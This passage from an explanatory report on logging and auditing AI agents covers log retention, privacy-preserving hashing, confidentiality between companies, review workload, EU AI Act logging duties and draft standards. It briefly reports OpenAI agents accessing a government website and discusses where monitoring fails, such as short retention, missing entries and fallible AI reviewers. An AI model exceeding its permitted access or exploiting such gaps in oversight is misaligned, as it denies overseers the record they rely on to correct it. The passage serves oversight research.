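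Even a well-designed log is useless if it is deleted before anyone discovers the incident. OpenAI discovered its agents' access to a New South Wales government website about three months after it happened. A log kept for only 24 hours, like OpenClaw's, would have been deleted by then. Sekar and colleagues note that skilled attackers often go undetected for many months, so even six months may be too short. Overseers can reduce this risk by suspending deletion as soon as they suspect an incident.

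### Privacy and confidentiality between companies

An agent's log can contain customers' messages, medical details or passwords. Keeping all of it conflicts with the principle in European privacy law that organizations should hold no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues reply that developers can record selectively, encrypt or redact, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown which of these methods would keep the evidence good enough for an audit.

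*aiAuthZ* calculates its chain from hashes of the sensitive contents, not the contents themselves, so the chain still passes every check after the contents are erased at the end of the retention period. The overseer can still prove that a decision took place and what it was, but can no longer read what the agent sent. Action coverage stays the same, but record fidelity falls. Hashing alone doesn't protect information that is easy to guess, such as phone numbers, because anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match, unless the system mixes in a secret value.

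Companies have a similar worry about one another. In Laws and colleagues' protocol, each agent passes the whole trace to the next, so a company late in the chain can read the work of every company before it. Companies could instead exchange only hashes during the work and show the entries to an independent auditor if there is a dispute. The auditor could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered the entries since the exchange, but a company could still refuse to hand its entries over. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how several companies could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record.

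### The labor of review

More records also take longer to read, which is why METR's team delegated most of its reading to AI. People may not need to read most logs, though. Software can check every action against simple rules, and people can review flagged cases, a random sample and anything connected to a known incident.

At Aegis's false-positive rate and two minutes per false alarm, 100,000 harmless calls a day would still give reviewers 40 hours of work every day. LogAct reduces this work by asking a language model to reconsider only the actions that its rules reject, but the model can also make mistakes. Laws and colleagues suggest running their auditor only when a user suspects a problem, which requires fewer audits but misses attacks that nobody notices. The reason to keep unread logs is that an overseer can decide to read them later, when it would be too late to record anything the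 system left out.

### Law and standards in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for "high-risk" systems. As Shaw summarizes it, Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide the systems and the organizations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on July 27, 2026. The new dates, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, are:

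- **December 2, 2027** for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
- **August 2, 2028** for systems built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

An agent isn't high-risk just because it can run commands or send email, so many coding agents and personal assistants will probably fall outside these duties. The Act also doesn't set a minimum share of actions a log must contain.

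Technical standards are meant to supply more detail, but the main ones were still drafts in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, had reached its final draft, while its European counterpart, EN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage and open for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists the international standard as a final draft. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log, what to record for monitoring after a system goes on sale, and what to tell users. Both standards cover AI systems in general, not specifically agents.

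Work on agent logs is less advanced. Shaw describes several proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, but these come from individuals, and the organization has no working group on the subject yet. One proposal, Agent Audit Trail, would require an entry before any high-risk action, and its latest version adds signed statements that a log is complete. According to another proposal, checking the entries can't establish that none are missing. A signed statement would therefore be the signer's promise, which an overseer could test only against evidence from outside the log.
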